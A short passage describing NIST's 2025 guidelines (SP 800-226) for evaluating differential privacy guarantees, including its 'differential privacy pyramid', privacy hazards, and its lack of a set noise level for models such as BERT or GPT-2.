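The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its final guidance on such claims, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226; Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), on 6 March 2025. NIST gives the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody could re-identify a person in a database, and says the lack of standards makes such promises hard to assess. The guidelines arrange the factors to check in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describe common pitfalls, called privacy hazards. They cover differential privacy in general, so they set no acceptable σ for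 BERT or GPT-2. They replace a withdrawn draft from December 2023.
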